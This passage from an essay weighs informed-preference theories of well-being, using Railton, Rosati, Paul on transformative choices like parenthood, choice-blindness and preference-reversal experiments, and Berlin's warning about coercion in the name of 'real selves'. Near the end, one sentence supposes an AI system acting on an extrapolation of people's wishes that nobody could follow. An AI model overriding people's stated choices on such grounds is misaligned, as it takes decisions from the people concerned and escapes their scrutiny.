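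According to gwern, Anton Tupa replied in a 2006 dissertation that a judge can assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes a mistake, which no method of judging lives could provide. Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory might escape the objection if it required less information. These replies make the theory more usable. If Ruth spent a week in the new town and talked to someone who had left a frail parent behind, she would be better informed, though still far from knowing everything.

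But if the information is incomplete, the verdict may depend on which facts it includes. Railton hoped to work out what a fully informed person would want in small steps. We can often tell how one new fact would change someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him, so a long series of such steps might show us what he would want with full information. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and calls this "a big 'if'". Ruth, for example, might take the news about her father differently if she had already learned how much she would enjoy the job.

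Someone could also accept that the informed selves disagree. A commenter on gwern's post suggests that if some of them recommend one life and some recommend another, neither life is better. This fits the view that some careers can't be ranked, but it means Ruth could consult a perfect model of her informed preferences and still get no answer.

A hedonist could avoid the disagreement by asking the informed self only which life felt better. Any judge who had the same experiences and remembered them accurately should give roughly the same answer. But the model would then be faithful only to Ruth's feelings, and her informed self might still want her to choose a less pleasant life.

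### An advisor who is too different

Rosati (1995) calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that a person has to care about its advice. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, her advisor has to empathise with them. But if the woman lacks empathy, her advisor's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

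Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. In Norlin's example, someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity. It takes a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. To appreciate both, an advisor would have to change so completely between them that she would have no stable character from which to prefer either.

*Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) points out that Railton's wording refers to what the advisor wants for the actual person but doesn't say how the advisor should decide. If Ruth-Plus wanted leisure for herself and hard work for Ruth, we would suspect her of spite before concluding that hard work was good for Ruth. We can't fix this by requiring the advisor to be benevolent, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed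 to define what that is.

Shemmer proposes a different requirement, that the advisor give only advice she could in principle justify to the actual person, or at least to somebody that person has good reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require. The convert sincerely wants the actual person to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual person to do so merely on hearing this. The requirement rules out such advice, but he argues that the theory then no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

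Norlin replies to Rosati that a theory can ask for less than full information, such as everything the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such a theory, because her objections are to advisors who know everything. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting a person's ideals among her motives. The tactless woman may wish she were more considerate, which would give her a reason of her own to listen to the empathetic advisor. Beaulieu's suggestion doesn't help if the woman has no such wish.

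The less a modeller corrects Ruth, the more easily she will recognise the result as what she wants, but the more of her mistakes the model will keep.

### Deciding whether to become a parent

Sobel's problem arises in some real-life decisions, and Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that whether to have a child is one of them. Hana is 34, healthy and financially secure. Guides for prospective parents would tell her to picture herself in five or ten years and ask whether a child would make her life happier or more meaningful. To choose rationally, she would estimate how good each outcome would be for her and pick the option with the higher expected value.

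Paul accepts that rough estimates are enough, but she denies that Hana can make even a rough one by imagining parenthood. Hana has never had an experience like having her own child, so she is in Mary's position before Mary leaves the room. Hana doesn't know what emotions and desires having a child would cause, or how intense they would be. Paul calls such experiences epistemically transformative, because a person can learn what they are like only by having them.

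The argument applies equally to deciding against a child. If Hana stays childless because she imagines parenthood would be tedious, she is also relying on a value she can't know. She would still need to know what being a parent would feel like if she chose for a different reason, such as a wish to pass on her genes, because the experience might be good or bad enough to outweigh that wish.

One reply is that Hana can ask parents. Richard Pettigrew and other philosophers argue that decision theory can treat an unknown value like any other unknown. After talking to parents who resemble her, Hana might give parenthood a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her, a 30 per cent chance of being worth 4 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −8. The expected value of parenthood would then be 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 8 = 6.4. On this view, if she values her life without a child at 5, she should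 have a child.

This reply shows that Hana can choose rationally, though not by the method that Paul criticises. She has to give other people's reports more weight than her own imagination, which many people would find an odd way to make such a personal decision. The reports may also mislead her if she is unlike the parents she asked. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests basing the choice instead on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become.

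Parenthood can also change what a person cares about most. Paul calls experiences that do this personally transformative. Such changes aren't always for the better. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which makes some people kinder and others more callous.

Suppose Hana now rates a life with a child at 3 and a life without one at 5, but would rate them at 9 and 2 after having a child. Even if she could forecast these later ratings perfectly, she would still have to decide whether her present or later ratings should count. Asking her fully informed self doesn't settle this. If the informed self has to go through parenthood to know what it is like, she may already have a parent's preferences.

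*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while she is leading it. Hana should therefore compare the 9 she would give her life as a parent with the rating she would give her childless life while living it. If that rating stayed at 5, parenthood would be better. But this view seems to favour any change that makes people pleased with the result, including the substance that makes Sisyphus love his stone. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to a person's past, present and future values. That seems fairer to all of Hana's selves, but she still has to choose the weights.

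The Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey expectant parents before and after the birth. They want to see whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned any other way. If most say yes, that would support Paul's account of how parenthood feels, but parents could be wrong about whether they could have known it beforehand.

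### Looking for a settled preference

Idealisation assumes that people already have preferences to correct. Some experiments suggest that people form at least part of a preference when someone asks for it.

In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including cases where they said later that they had suspected something, they detected no more than 26 per cent of the switches. Many people gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.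 Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

Similar tricks work outside the laboratory. In a supermarket, Hall, Johansson and colleagues had 180 shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then asked them to taste or smell their choice again but secretly gave them the one they had rejected. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. Before a Swedish general election, the researchers secretly altered voters' answers to a political survey to favour the opposing side. The voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changes on average, and 92 per cent accepted the altered overall result as their own.

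These results show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, so Ruth may have partly invented her reasons after she decided. People could still have preferences, since someone can prefer one face to another, forget which she picked, and trust that the photograph in her hand is the right one. The political results are harder to explain this way because voters might be expected to know their own opinions, but they too were looking at a form with answers that appeared to be in their own handwriting.

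Preference reversals are a more direct challenge. One bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. Another offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their expected values are about $3.86 and $3.85. People often choose the safer of two such bets but set a higher minimum selling price on the riskier one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they chose the safer one. David Grether and Charles Plott, two economists who suspected a flaw in the earlier experiments, found in 1979 that the pattern persisted when people played for real money.

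An observer would conclude from these people's choices that they preferred the safer bet, but would conclude the opposite from the prices they put on the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they set a price than when they choose between bets. If they are right, it is unclear which answer an idealised preference should keep, since a fully informed person would know the odds and the prizes but could still weigh them either way.

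However, other evidence suggests that many preferences are fairly stable. The Americans in the interview study mostly repeated their survey answers two weeks later, and most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stay the same. Choices can also become more consistent with experience. In 1996, James Cox and Grether reported that the reversals largely disappeared when people repeatedly traded such bets in a certain kind of auction. The participants may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or they may have learned to be consistent by trading.

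People therefore seem most likely to construct their preferences when the options are unfamiliar or matter little to them. Ruth has probably never weighed a salary of £95,000 against a town she hardly knows, so the wording of the letter might influence her a good deal. But she has wanted to see her father for years, and it would be hard to persuade her that she hadn't.

### The rational agent inside

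Economists have a similar dispute about choices. When a person's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists try to remove the effects of error and treat what remains as the person's true preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "preference purification" in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They object that it assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no psychological evidence of such an agent.

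Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden discuss a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. An economist who wants to remove the errors from his choices has to work out which he would take if he reasoned perfectly. They imagine the customer with unlimited attention, memory and self-control, but with the same feelings as before. He might still feel more like eating whatever was at the front. This would not be an error of logic or fact, so removing his errors would not reveal whether he truly preferred cake or fruit.

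Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and they are better evidence when they don't rest on false beliefs. If Ruth accepts the job because she wrongly thinks the firm will pay her rent, her brother can discount that choice without assuming that she has a complete and consistent set of hidden preferences.

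This answer works well for false beliefs but is less helpful with the cafeteria customer, who has none to correct. Hausman can say that in such cases economists need other evidence of what would benefit the customer, but then they are no longer finding out what he really prefers.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler are the best-known defenders of using such corrections in policy. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), they describe poor decisions as those people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. They point out that a cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, and any order will influence what people eat. They argue that she may as well choose an order she thinks will make the customers better off by their own judgement, as long as they can still take what they like.

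Sugden objects that this judgement may not exist until somebody has arranged the food. In a 2018 reply, Sunstein distinguishes several cases. Some people already know what they want, like a driver who uses satellite navigation to reach an address. Others want help with self-control. But sometimes people would be content with either arrangement, or would come to prefer whichever one they got. Sunstein accepts that in these cases their own judgement doesn't identify a single best arrangement.

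That concession is compatible with most of the practical proposals, but it gives up the claim that there is always a true preference for a policymaker to serve. The two sides also disagree about self-control. Sugden argues that someone who says she ought to eat less cake may not want help doing so, and may regard the occasional slice as a reasonable indulgence. Joan's regret every morning is stronger evidence of a mistake, but even that depends on how much weight to give what she says relative to what she does.

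### Berlin's warning

Isaiah Berlin saw a political danger in claims about what people really want. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he describes thinkers who divide a person into a "real" self, which is rational and knows its true goals, and a lower self ruled by impulse. They may then identify the real self with something larger than the person, such as a church or a state. Rulers who accept this picture can ignore what people say they want and "bully, oppress, torture them in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves".

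Berlin thought that coercing people for their own good could sometimes be justified, such as when a government forces them to accept a public health measure that they would choose if they understood it better. But he insisted that this is still coercion. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

All the theories of idealised preference concern what someone would choose if she were different. Their defenders can reply that knowing what is good for a person doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him. Ruth's informed self might also want her to decide for herself, even at the risk of getting it wrong, because living by her own judgement matters to her.

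This is a good answer to the claim that idealised preferences lead directly to coercion, but it is less reassuring about how people with power would use them. Ruth can correct her brother if he misreports what she said, but she would struggle much more to refute his claim about what she would want if she knew everything, because he can attribute any disagreement to her ignorance. The problem would be worse if an AI system acted on an extrapolation that nobody could follow.

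Shemmer's requirement that advice be justifiable to the person offers some protection if the advisor actually has to give the justification. If Ruth's brother is convinced she would regret leaving, he can tell her why and show her what he has learned about the firm. Unlike an incapacitated patient, Ruth can make her own decision, so he has no right to hide the letter until Friday has passed, even if he is right that she would regret leaving.
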